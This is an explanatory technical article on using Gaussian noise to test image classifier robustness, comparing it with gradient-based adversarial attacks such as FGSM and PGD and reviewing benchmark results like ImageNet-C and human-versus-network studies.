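# Gaussian noise as a baseline test of image classifier robustness, and how it compares with crafted attacks

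## What is Gaussian noise, and why is it the reference perturbation?

Gaussian noise is random variation whose values follow the normal distribution, or bell curve. Researchers use it for their simplest check of the robustness of image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. They add the noise to the pixels of a test image and see whether the label stays correct. The check also gives them a baseline for adversarial attacks, in which an algorithm picks small changes to the pixels that will cause an error.

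### Images as points

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue channel. Listing all the channel values gives d numbers, so the image corresponds to a point in d-dimensional space. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, are 32 by 32 pixels, so d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, d is 150,528. Image files usually store channel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers commonly divide these by 255, so that every value lies between 0 and 1 and the valid images fill a d-dimensional cube. A perturbation δ of an image x is also a list of d numbers, and the perturbed image is x + δ.

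A classifier computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. Neural networks usually convert the scores with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive, add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y, where θ stands for the network's parameters. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to y. It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and grows as the probability falls. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss. With θ held fixed, the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels gives, for each channel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss and how steeply the loss rises.

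The decision boundary is the surface in image space where the classifier's answer changes. A linear classifier with two labels answers according to the sign of w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Its boundary is flat, and the distance from x to it is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the length of w. A neural network has a curved boundary, and there is no practical way to compute the distance exactly for large networks.

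A classifier is invariant to a perturbation when its prediction is the same with and without it, whether or not that prediction is correct. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) measures correctness and invariance separately. Corruption robustness is the average probability that the prediction on the altered image x′ matches the true label, f(x′) = y. Perturbation robustness is the average probability that it matches the prediction on the original image, f(x′) = f(x). A classifier that labels a frog as a bird both with and without noise has zero corruption robustness on that image and perfect perturbation robustness. Most noise tests report noise accuracy, which is a form of corruption robustness. It counts errors that were present before the noise was added, so readers also need the accuracy on clean images to separate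 those from errors the noise causes.

### The noise test

Gaussian noise adds an independent random value to each of an image's d pixel channels. The values are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, so about two thirds of them lie between −σ and σ. At σ = 0.1, a typical channel changes by about 25 of its 255 grey levels, which a viewer sees as obvious grain.

1. Take a test image with a known label and choose a noise level σ.
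2. Draw d independent values from the normal distribution and add them to the d channels.
3. Clip the result to the valid pixel range.
4. Classify the noisy image and record whether the answer matches the label.
5. Repeat over many images, and over several draws for each image if single images matter.
6. Repeat the whole procedure for a series of σ values and report noise accuracy against σ.

Accuracy measured under Gaussian noise is an estimate, and its sampling error is easy to calculate. An accuracy of 90 per cent over 10,000 images, with one noise draw each, has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, which is small enough to compare classifiers. Estimating the error rate on a single image takes more draws. If a classifier makes no errors on 1,000 noisy copies of one image, its true error rate on that image could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

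Adding Gaussian noise to an image can push a channel value below 0 or above 1, outside the valid range. Clipping resets such a value to the nearest limit: clip(v) = max(0, min(1, v)). Rauber and Bethge (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, point out that whenever clipping changes a value, it makes the perturbation smaller, so the noise that reaches the classifier is weaker than the nominal σ.

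How much clipping weakens the noise depends on the image. At σ = 0.1, clipping affects a mid-grey channel at 0.5 only when the noise exceeds five standard deviations, which almost never happens. In a pure white channel at 1, clipping cancels every positive draw, about half of them, leaving noise with a mean of about −0.4σ and half its original mean square. Images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, are almost entirely black and white, so the noise loses nearly 30 per cent of its length. The clipped noise is also no longer symmetric, and its distribution depends on the image.

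Rauber and Bethge address this by setting the length of the noise after clipping. Their program draws the noise δ, then finds the scale η at which the length of clip(x + ηδ) − x equals the target. As η grows, each channel's contribution rises until the channel reaches its limit, then stays constant. This makes the problem piecewise linear (in η², for Euclidean length), so the program can solve it exactly. Earlier software searched for the right scale by trial and error. A noise test can therefore hold constant either σ before clipping or the length after it, and the two conventions give different results on very dark or very bright images.

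### How large the noise is

Comparing noise with an attack requires a measure of size, and researchers mostly use two. The L2 norm of a perturbation, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), is the straight-line distance between the original image and the perturbed one. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single channel, so a limit of 8/255 allows every channel to move by up to eight grey levels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

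The L2 norm of Gaussian noise is about σ√d, because each squared value δᵢ² has an expected value of σ² and the d squares add up to about σ²d. With d = 3,072 and σ = 0.1, the norm is 0.1 × 55.4, or about 5.54. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, and note that in three dimensions the same noise would have a norm of only about 0.17.

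The length also hardly varies from draw to draw. Its standard deviation is roughly σ/√2 (here 0.07) however large d is, so nearly all draws have lengths between 5.3 and 5.8. Before clipping, the noisy copies of an image therefore lie close to the surface of a sphere of radius σ√d around it, with practically none near the centre, although noise is often pictured as a cloud that is densest in the middle. Much of the later comparison with attacks depends on the noisy copies lying near this surface.

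The same noise has a different size in the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single channel value. The largest of 3,072 normal draws is typically about 3.7σ in absolute value, so at σ = 0.1 at least one channel value changes by more than 90 grey levels. Whether noise is "the same size" as an attack therefore depends on the norm, and a comparison means little unless it states which norm it uses.

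### Adversarial examples, FGSM and PGD

An adversarial example is an image deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the perturbation r with the smallest norm ‖r‖₂ that makes the classifier give the perturbed image x + r a chosen wrong label, while keeping x + r within the valid range from 0 to 1. Much later work instead fixes an attack budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed in a stated norm, and looks for the highest loss within that budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write this as the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in an allowed set S. Gradient-based attacks approximate that maximum.

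The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

It takes the gradient of the loss once and moves every channel by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

Each step has size α and uses a newly computed gradient. The projection Π then moves the result to the nearest point within the budget, which for an L∞ budget means clipping each channel to within ε of its original value. Mądry and colleagues run PGD many times from random points inside the budget, because a single run may stop at a local maximum of the loss. As with noise, a final clip keeps the pixels valid.

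*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced FGSM and gave a justification for the L∞ norm. Cameras and image files with 8 bits per channel discard differences smaller than one grey level, so a classifier should not change its answer when every channel changes by less than that. This argument does not cover much larger perturbation budgets such as 8/255, which rest on the looser claim that people still see the same object.

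The FGSM formula also makes it easy to match the size of an attack to that of Gaussian noise. When every channel changes by exactly ε, the L2 norm is ε√d, the same as for Gaussian noise with σ = ε. At 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, both have a norm of about 1.74. They differ only in direction and in how evenly they spread the change over the channels.

### Average and worst case

Ford and colleagues define robustness to noise and to attacks in terms of the error set E, which contains all the points in image space that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a random noisy image falls outside E, so accuracy under noise depends on how much of the noise distribution lies in E. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean image lies farther than ε from the nearest point of E, so it depends on how close the nearest error is.

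Suppose a classifier correctly labels 999 of 1,000 noisy copies of an image, and the one failure lies within the attack budget. Its noise accuracy on that image is 99.9 per cent, but its worst-case score is zero because a single error within the budget counts as failure. Noise is even less informative about the worst case in high dimensions, where draws can land far outside the budget. Draws at σ = 0.1 have a length of about 5.5, while Ford and colleagues capped their L2 attack at a length of 1. An error found at length 5.5 is not by itself an adversarial example under such a budget.

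The average is also easier to measure than the maximum. Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the average, and more samples can make that estimate as precise as needed. PGD may miss the worst perturbation, so an error may exist even when PGD finds none. Adversarial accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after a stated attack, is therefore an upper limit on the share that is safe from every perturbation within the budget. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that PGD comes close to the best that any gradient-based method can do, and they have considerable experimental support for this.

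### Why Gaussian noise, and how well the reasons hold

Many random perturbations could serve as a reference. Gaussian noise became the usual one for a mixture of reasons, some much better than others.

Gaussian noise can be generated without any knowledge of the model, including its weights or gradients. Rauber and Bethge describe the noise test as a naive adversarial attack that draws its perturbation independently of the image. The same noisy images can therefore be used to test any number of classifiers, whereas FGSM crafts its perturbation against a particular one. This is a sound reason to use Gaussian noise as the reference, but it applies equally to uniform noise and blur, which do not depend on the model either.

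Testing with noise also takes little compute per image. Each noisy image needs one forward pass through the network, while PGD needs a forward and a backward pass for every step. Finding a rare error can still take many draws. An error that occurs in a millionth of draws takes about a million passes to find, while Ford and colleagues gave PGD 200 steps per noisy image in one of their experiments. Another laboratory can reproduce the draws exactly from a recorded random seed, but repeating the test exactly also depends on details that are easy to leave out of a paper, such as the clipping convention or whether σ refers to raw or rescaled pixels. File format matters too. Hendrycks and Dietterich store their ImageNet-C benchmark images as lightly compressed JPEGs, and they acknowledge that the images with Gaussian noise therefore also carry a little compression damage.

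Gaussian noise favours no direction, because its probability density depends only on its length. Among random perturbations with independent channels, only zero-mean normal noise with one common σ has this property. Uniform noise, for instance, fills a cube and reaches farther towards the corners than towards the faces. The neutrality applies to pixel coordinates, not to what pictures contain, and clipping breaks it near black and white. Photographs are smooth over large areas, while independent noise jumps from one pixel to the next, so the test measures a classifier's response to fine grain much more than its response to, say, a gradual change in lighting. Favouring no direction also doesn't make the noise a thorough search for errors. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* observes that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, including the gradient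 that an attack would follow.

Realism is a weaker reason to use Gaussian noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich include it among their common corruptions because it can appear in low light. According to a computational photography text from MIT CSAIL, the value of one pixel over many frames of a still scene is approximately Gaussian, but its spread depends on brightness. Light arrives as discrete photons, whose random count produces shot noise with a variance proportional to the signal, and the sensor's electronics add a constant amount of read noise. *Reconstructing the Noise Manifold for Image Denoising* (2020) models the measured value of a pixel with true brightness y as having mean y and variance σ_r² + σ_s·y, where σ_r and σ_s depend on the camera and its sensitivity setting. Using a single σ for the whole image omits the σ_s·y term.

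In dim scenes, sensor noise also differs from a Gaussian in shape. *Poisson2Gaussian* (2026), a study of image denoising, models sensor noise as a scaled Poisson count plus a Gaussian term. It finds that the noise is skewed at low photon counts and approaches a Gaussian (still with brightness-dependent variance) only as the count rises. Read noise, which constant Gaussian noise describes best, makes up a larger share of the total in low light, but the shot noise is then at its least Gaussian.

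This all applies to raw sensor data, which classifiers rarely receive. *Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (2022) describes how the camera's processing, much of it nonlinear, amplifies and distorts the sensor noise, and how steps such as clipping and sharpening add more. Sharpening also combines neighbouring pixels, so their errors are no longer independent. Gaussian noise added to a finished image therefore only roughly approximates the noise in a real photograph, and accuracy at σ = 0.1 does not reliably predict how a classifier will perform on night photographs from a particular camera.

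The last reason, and the most important for theory, is that Gaussian noise allows exact calculation. A linear function of Gaussian noise is also Gaussian, so for a linear classifier the noise shifts w·x + b by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. A correctly classified image at distance D from the boundary is therefore misclassified with probability Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. At D = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, that is Φ(−2), or 2.3 per cent, with no sampling needed. Cohen and colleagues use the same properties to prove a tight L2 robustness guarantee for a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image.

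Exact results are harder to get for neural networks. In *Analytic Expressions for Probabilistic Moments of PL-DNN with Gaussian Input*, Bibi, Alfadly and Ghanem derive the exact mean output, under Gaussian input, of a small network with a linear layer, a ReLU layer (which sets negative values to zero) and another linear layer. Their formula for the second moment, which is needed to calculate the variance, assumes input centred on zero and no constant term in the first layer. Deeper networks need a linear approximation before the formulas apply. When Bibi and colleagues checked the results for LeNet, an early digit classifier, against simulations with 75,000 noisy inputs each, the mean was close for most labels, but the variance was off by a factor of about two. The probability of each label is even harder to calculate. Cohen and colleagues say that nobody can compute it exactly for a neural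 network, and they estimate it by sampling, with a stated confidence. The formulas also assume noise without clipping, so even in the linear case they describe a slightly different test from the one most people run.

Researchers have used Gaussian noise as the control since the paper that introduced adversarial examples. In that paper, Szegedy and colleagues listed error rates under Gaussian noise beside those for their crafted images, and the noise caused far fewer errors. They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel, which is the L2 norm divided by √d, so a crafted perturbation and a noise level σ could be compared on the same scale.

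## What does a noise test show about tolerance of random variation?

Classifiers lose accuracy gradually as σ rises. Ford and colleagues measured this loss in Inception v3, a convolutional network, which scans an image with small learned filters. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The network labelled 75.9 per cent of clean test images correctly, but averaged 40.3 per cent over five levels of Gaussian noise from σ = 0.08 to σ = 0.38.

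Some of this loss occurs because the training images contained no added noise. Ford and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images and tested them at the same σ, which removes most of that effect. Inception v3 then scored 73.9 per cent at σ = 0.1, 65.2 per cent at 0.4 and 54.0 per cent at 0.8. A network for the much smaller CIFAR-10 images lost accuracy faster as σ rose, from 94.8 per cent at σ = 0.025 to 77.5 per cent at 0.15 and 62.2 per cent at 0.25, although CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

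Image size probably explains much of the difference. Averaging n pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation from σ to σ/√n, and an object in an ImageNet photograph covers far more pixels than one in a 32 by 32 image, so a network can average over more pixels. The same σ is therefore a harder test on small images, and a noise curve measured at one resolution does not apply to another.

### The ImageNet-C noise levels and scores

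Many published noise scores come from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich built by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five severities. The three noise corruptions are Gaussian noise, shot noise and impulse noise, which replaces randomly chosen values with the darkest or brightest possible. *ConwayNet* (2026), a study of a network design inspired by the Game of Life, uses a longer series of Gaussian noise levels that begins with ImageNet-C's five. The table gives their σ values and three quantities calculated from them. The L2 norm is for a 224 by 224 colour image before clipping.

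| Severity | σ | σ in grey levels (of 255) | L2 norm | Mid-grey values clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 31 | almost none |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 47 | almost none |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 70 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 101 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 147 | 19% |

*ConwayNet* continues the series up to σ = 1.2. At that level, clipping turns about two thirds of mid-grey values pure black or pure white, and raising σ further changes the picture less and less. If a noise curve flattens at high σ, the cause may be clipping rather than the classifier.

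Hendrycks and Dietterich combine the five severities into one score, the Corruption Error:

CE = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅).

Here E₁ to E₅ are the tested network's error rates at each severity, and A₁ to A₅ are those of AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts easy and hard corruptions on a similar scale, so the hardest ones don't dominate the average over all 15, called the mean Corruption Error.

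The original scores, from 2019, are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that noise tolerance had improved little as accuracy on clean images rose. VGG-11 (2014) made 29 per cent fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images, yet its Gaussian noise score was 97. ResNet-50 (2015) made 45 per cent fewer errors than AlexNet on clean images and had a Gaussian noise score of 80.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, so that it measures only the error the corruption adds. Averaged over all corruptions, this score was worse for the ResNets than for AlexNet. For Gaussian noise alone, the published figures imply that ResNet-50 also scored worse, provided that AlexNet's average error in the noise was below about 98 per cent. ResNet-50 was still more accurate than AlexNet in noise because its clean error was much lower,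 even though noise raised its error by more percentage points.

A score relative to AlexNet is also hard to interpret when AlexNet gets almost every image wrong. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), AlexNet labelled 40.6 per cent of images correctly after a change of brightness and 4.7 per cent after Gaussian noise was added. If AlexNet's average error were 90 per cent, a Corruption Error of 80 would mean the tested network still got 72 per cent of the noisy images wrong. Raw accuracy at each severity is more informative, and readers can calculate the relative score from it.

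Corruption Error measures whether predictions are correct. To measure whether they stay the same under noise, Hendrycks and Dietterich made a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P. Each of its noise sequences is a clean image followed by copies with very faint noise. The score is the proportion of noisy copies that the classifier labels differently from the clean image, again relative to AlexNet. They found that the two kinds of robustness are not closely related across network designs, so a good ImageNet-C score does not guarantee stable predictions under faint noise.

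### Scores of current models

Newer models trained on hundreds of millions of images from the web do much better on ImageNet-C as a whole. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models and used a version of ImageNet-C with 16 broad classes for comparison. Average accuracy stayed close to or above 60 per cent, and the scores had levelled off so much that the benchmark no longer separated the models well.

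Li and colleagues argue that these scores may no longer measure what they used to. ImageNet contains mostly clean photographs, so noise was new to a network trained on it. Web collections such as LAION-400M already contain noisy and blurred pictures, and the researchers easily found examples that resemble ImageNet-C images. They also compared the image collections by the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in a network's internal features. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own benchmark of deliberately artificial distortions. These findings show that similar images were available in training, but not that exposure to them caused the high scores. A web-trained model's good result in noise could reflect either general tolerance or practice on similar images.

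Strong noise still lowers these models' accuracy. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, includes tests of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. CLIP can classify an image by choosing the class description that fits it best. Its accuracy dropped visibly starting at severity 3 for Gaussian noise (σ = 0.18) and severity 4 for shot noise. Only these two corruptions lowered accuracy consistently across the models tested. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 on the grounds that it alters the images too drastically.

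*Technical note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026) gives more detailed figures, comparing eight methods on each of three pretrained models. It uses CIFAR-10-C, the small-image edition of the benchmark, which has its own σ values for the severity levels. The table lists the best result among the eight methods for each model in Gaussian noise, where random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time.

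| Model | Severity 2 | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 62.7% | 50.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.3% | 41.6% |
| DINOv3 ViT-S/16 | 49.9% | 39.4% |

The small version of DINOv3, a recent family of models that learn from images without labels, did slightly worse here than the much older ResNet-50. The choice of method mattered more than the choice of model. At severity 3, CLIP's accuracy ranged from 12.0 to 50.8 per cent depending on the method. All three models are modest in size, so the figures are a poor guide to how the largest models of 2026 would perform.

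There is less evidence on multimodal chat models. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since superseded, on their new distortions but not on Gaussian noise. *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) added Gaussian noise to the images in several question-answering tests. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about pictures, fell from 58.2 to 56.5 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in photographs. Its score on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, rose slightly from 23.3 to 24.2. These small changes are hard to compare with classification results because a model can answer some of the questions from the wording alone.

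### People compared with networks

Early comparisons found that people tolerated noise much better than networks did. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) asked 15 people, recruited online, to sort pictures of dogs into ten breeds. They used Gaussian noise with σ from 40 to 200 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.16 to 0.78 on a 0 to 1 scale. They chose this range because people were still highly accurate at σ = 100 in preliminary tests. That level, about 0.39, is slightly stronger than the ImageNet-C level that *SwordBench* excludes as too drastic. People and networks performed about equally on clean images, but people outperformed VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50 on noisy ones, even after Dodge and Karam had fine-tuned the networks on noisy images.

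The size of that lead is less certain. The fine-tuning set contained only 250 photographs, and people could take their time and look at example pictures of each breed while they decided. The procedure may also have favoured people, because each image appeared first at the highest noise level, and after a correct answer Dodge and Karam assumed success at every lower level. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would have a 10 per cent chance of being right at the first level, but a 41 per cent chance of at least one correct guess by the fifth. The networks went through the same procedure, but in heavy noise the ones without fine-tuning gave nearly every image the same one or two labels, so repeated attempts would have helped them much less.

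Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, ran a more tightly controlled comparison in a laboratory. Observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patterned mask meant to limit them to quick, first-pass recognition, and then chose one of 16 categories such as dog, car or chair. The noise was uniform rather than Gaussian, with a random value between −w and w added to each pixel of a greyscale image. The researchers first reduced the images' contrast to 30 per cent, which makes the noise stronger relative to the picture. Noise of width w = 0.1 has a standard deviation of 0.058, but at 30 per cent contrast it is comparable to σ = 0.19 on a full-contrast image.

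At that width people were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 6.25 per cent for guessing. They were clearly more accurate in uniform noise than all three networks tested (ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet). People spread their wrong answers fairly evenly over the categories, while ResNet-152 classified almost every very noisy image as a bottle. The networks became more confident again at some of the higher noise levels, so their confidence did not indicate that an image had become unreadable.

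Three years later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, one of them with uniform noise. The best models now matched or exceeded people on most of the sets. Larger training sets made the biggest difference, more than any change in network design. People again had only 200 milliseconds to look at each image, so the results give little evidence of what they could do with more time. In 2025, Li and colleagues gave their 19 observers 2.5 seconds per image, and the best models still equalled or beat the best observers, but that study used artificial distortions such as mosaics and stickers rather than noise.

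People and models can be equally accurate yet find different images difficult. The 2021 study measured this with error consistency, the extent to which two observers get the same images right and wrong beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. The correction for chance is necessary because two observers who are each right 95 per cent of the time agree on at least 90 per cent of images even if they never make the same mistake. By this measure, people still resembled each other much more than they resembled the models, while most models made similar errors to one another. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) extends this work to 31 models, including several that combine vision and language, using the same human data.

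### Training on one noise and testing on another

A network can tolerate one kind of noise extremely well and still fail on another that looks much the same to a person. In their 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on a single type of distortion. Each network far outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on. But the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed close to chance on uniform noise, which looks similar. The network trained on uniform noise did no better on salt-and-pepper noise.

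Training on more kinds of distortion hardly helped networks handle a new one. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks, one on every distortion in the set except uniform noise and the other on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Each network reached high accuracy on all eight distortions it had trained on, but only 11 to 14 per cent on the one left out. A network trained on the omitted noise scored above 70 per cent, so the images were still recognisable.

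Later results show that this failure is not inevitable. When Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 with Gaussian noise, its average accuracy rose from 38.7 to 67.5 per cent on shot noise and from 38.0 to 66.4 per cent on impulse noise, although it had trained on neither. Impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise, so the second result is nearly the opposite of what Geirhos and colleagues found. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports that training with carefully tuned Gaussian and speckle noise (noise that scales with brightness) also improves robustness to many unseen corruptions. With ResNet-50, this training was enough to match the best previous results on ImageNet-C.

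Several differences in design could explain the disagreement. Geirhos and colleagues used low-contrast greyscale images for both kinds of noise, a training set about a fifth the size of ImageNet, and salt-and-pepper noise that replaced up to 95 per cent of pixels. ImageNet-C impulse noise, at its highest severity, replaces 27 per cent of values in full-colour, full-contrast images. Because the experiments differed in all these ways at once, it is unclear from the results which difference matters most.

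The range of noise levels used in training may matter too. *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) draws σ from a distribution during training, because a network trained at one fixed σ can memorise that level and generalise poorly to other noise. *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs* (2023) found that networks trained on other types of noise were not robust enough against salt-and-pepper noise, and recommends filtering it out or alternating it with Gaussian noise in training.

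Noise tolerance can also arise without any noise in training. In the 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, three models trained with a self-supervised method called SimCLR did notably well on images with uniform noise, although their training images were altered only by cropping, flipping, colour changes and blur. Ordinary supervised networks trained with the same alterations did equally well, so the tolerance came from the alterations rather than the learning method.

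A network's result on a noise test therefore depends partly on its training data. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the ImageNet-C corruptions but allow training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. If tolerance carries over from uniform to Gaussian noise, a network trained on uniform noise has an advantage over one trained only on clean photographs, even though both follow the rule.

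### How JPEG compression changes the score

The light JPEG compression of the ImageNet-C files can greatly affect the score. Ford and colleagues tested Inception v3, trained with Gaussian noise, at the highest ImageNet-C severity. Accuracy was 57 per cent when they added the noise in memory, immediately before classification, but 10 per cent on the benchmark's published JPEG files with the same nominal noise. In one example, the network identified a space shuttle with 99 per cent confidence in the uncompressed image but labelled the compressed version a submarine, although a person can barely see the difference between the two.

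JPEG compression divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, with the coarsest rounding for the finest patterns. Gaussian noise consists largely of fine detail, so the rounding alters it and makes previously independent errors in neighbouring pixels correlated. The result is in effect a different kind of noise from the independent noise a network may have learned to ignore.

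The averages over all five severities show which networks suffer most:

| Inception v3 training | Noise added in memory | Published JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| With Gaussian noise | 67.5% | 40.3% |

JPEG compression lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by less than 4 percentage points and the noise-trained network's by 27. Measured on the JPEG files, noise training appeared to gain less than 4 points, compared with 27 on uncompressed images kept in memory. Geirhos and colleagues had checked for a similar effect in 2018 by saving their noisy test images as both JPEG and lossless PNG files, and found no noteworthy difference. They tested networks without noise training, for which Ford and colleagues also found only a small effect.

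The older ImageNet-C scores for ordinary networks are therefore fairly reliable, but scores for noise-trained networks should be reported with a description of how the noise reached the classifier. CIFAR-10-C avoids JPEG damage because its files store pixel values without compression. *ConwayNet* also avoids it by adding the noise in memory, then rounds the values to 8 bits to match the precision of an image file.

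### What a noise curve supports

A noise curve estimates a classifier's average accuracy on images like those in the test set when independent Gaussian noise is added at a given σ. Because accuracy changes smoothly with σ, it is reasonable to interpolate between two tested levels. The curve is of little use for predicting accuracy above the highest level tested.

The average also hides differences between images. Ford and colleagues estimated a separate error rate for each CIFAR-10 test image, using a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1. About 40 per cent of the images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. For many images, a test with one noisy copy would therefore show no error, even though the network gets some other noisy copies wrong.

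Tolerance of other kinds of change needs its own tests. Dodge and Karam found that people lost accuracy faster in blur than in noise, while networks did the reverse, so which is harder depends on the observer. Tolerance of noise can also rise while tolerance of fog and contrast changes falls, as Ford and colleagues found when they trained classifiers with Gaussian noise. A noise test is even an unreliable guide to tolerance of Gaussian noise with a pattern in it. An ordinary MNIST network tested by Ford and colleagues was 96.9 per cent accurate in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3. Its accuracy was only 63.3 per cent when they kept just the part of the noise along the 100 main directions in which the digit images vary, even though this made the noise smaller.

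## How much weaker is Gaussian noise than a gradient-based attack?

At the same L2 norm, Gaussian noise is far weaker than a gradient-based attack. A simple attack can make an ordinary network misclassify nearly every test image, while noise of the same size raises the error rate by less than one percentage point. In experiments comparing the two, the noise needed an L2 norm about five times that of the attack to cause a failure rate of even a few per cent. The exact ratio depends on how researchers match the sizes and what they count as a failure.

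### What counts as the same size

Gaussian noise with σ = ε matches the L2 norm of a sign attack such as FGSM, but its L∞ norm is larger. In an image with 3,072 channel values, the largest change is typically about 3.7ε, and about a third of the values change by more than ε. The noise can therefore cause errors through changes that the attack's L∞ limit rules out.

For a typical draw to stay entirely within the L∞ budget, σ must drop to about ε/3.7, which leaves the noise with only 27 per cent of the attack's L2 norm. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, σ must drop to about ε/4.6, which leaves only 22 per cent. Adding +ε or −ε to each channel at random would match a sign attack in both norms, but the noise would no longer be Gaussian.

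For an attack with an L2 budget ε, the matching noise level is σ = ε/√d. A budget of 1 on a CIFAR-10 image corresponds to σ = 0.018, or fewer than five grey levels.

Researchers can measure the gap between noise and an attack by comparing error rates for perturbations of equal size, or by comparing the sizes at which errors appear. For an attack, that size is the length of the shortest successful perturbation found for each image. For noise, the size means little without a failure rate, because the probability of an error rises gradually with σ. Noise that causes an error once in 2,000 draws can be much shorter than noise that causes an error in half of all draws.

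### The noise control of Szegedy and colleagues

Szegedy and colleagues used MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels and one channel. They measured distortion as a root mean square, so a distortion of 0.06 corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.7 and to Gaussian noise with σ = 0.06.

Their best-matched comparison used three small, fully connected networks with sigmoid units. They trained two on one half of the MNIST training images and the third on the other half. For each network, they crafted perturbations of the test images with average distortions of 0.058 to 0.062. They also tested Gaussian noise at σ = 0.06. The table shows error rates on the test images, and the network names give the number of units in each layer.

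| Network | Clean images | Gaussian noise | Images crafted for the other networks | Images crafted for this network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10, first half | 2.0% | 2.2% | 6.3% and 8.2% | 100% |
| 123-456-10, first half | 2.1% | 2.6% | 8.2% and 26.2% | 100% |
| 100-100-10, second half | 2.1% | 2.4% | 5.1% and 5.9% | 100% |

The noise added at most half a percentage point to the clean error. The attack's 100 per cent error figures were guaranteed, because it searched each image until it found an error. The more informative result is how small the successful perturbations were.

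Images crafted for a different network, like noise, require no knowledge of the network under test, yet they caused at least twice as many errors as noise of about the same size. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the crafted perturbations to a distortion of 0.1, the error rates on the other networks rose to between 22 and 98 per cent, compared with 2.6 to 2.8 per cent for Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1. Lack of access to the network therefore explains only part of the weakness of noise, because the direction of a crafted perturbation matters even for a network the attacker has never seen.

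A second experiment tested six classifiers on training images. Two were sigmoid networks that made no errors on the clean images. Crafted perturbations with average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced their accuracy to zero. Noise at σ = 0.1 caused no errors in either network. Noise at σ = 0.3, about five times the size of the attacks, caused them to misclassify 5.0 and 4.3 per cent of the images.

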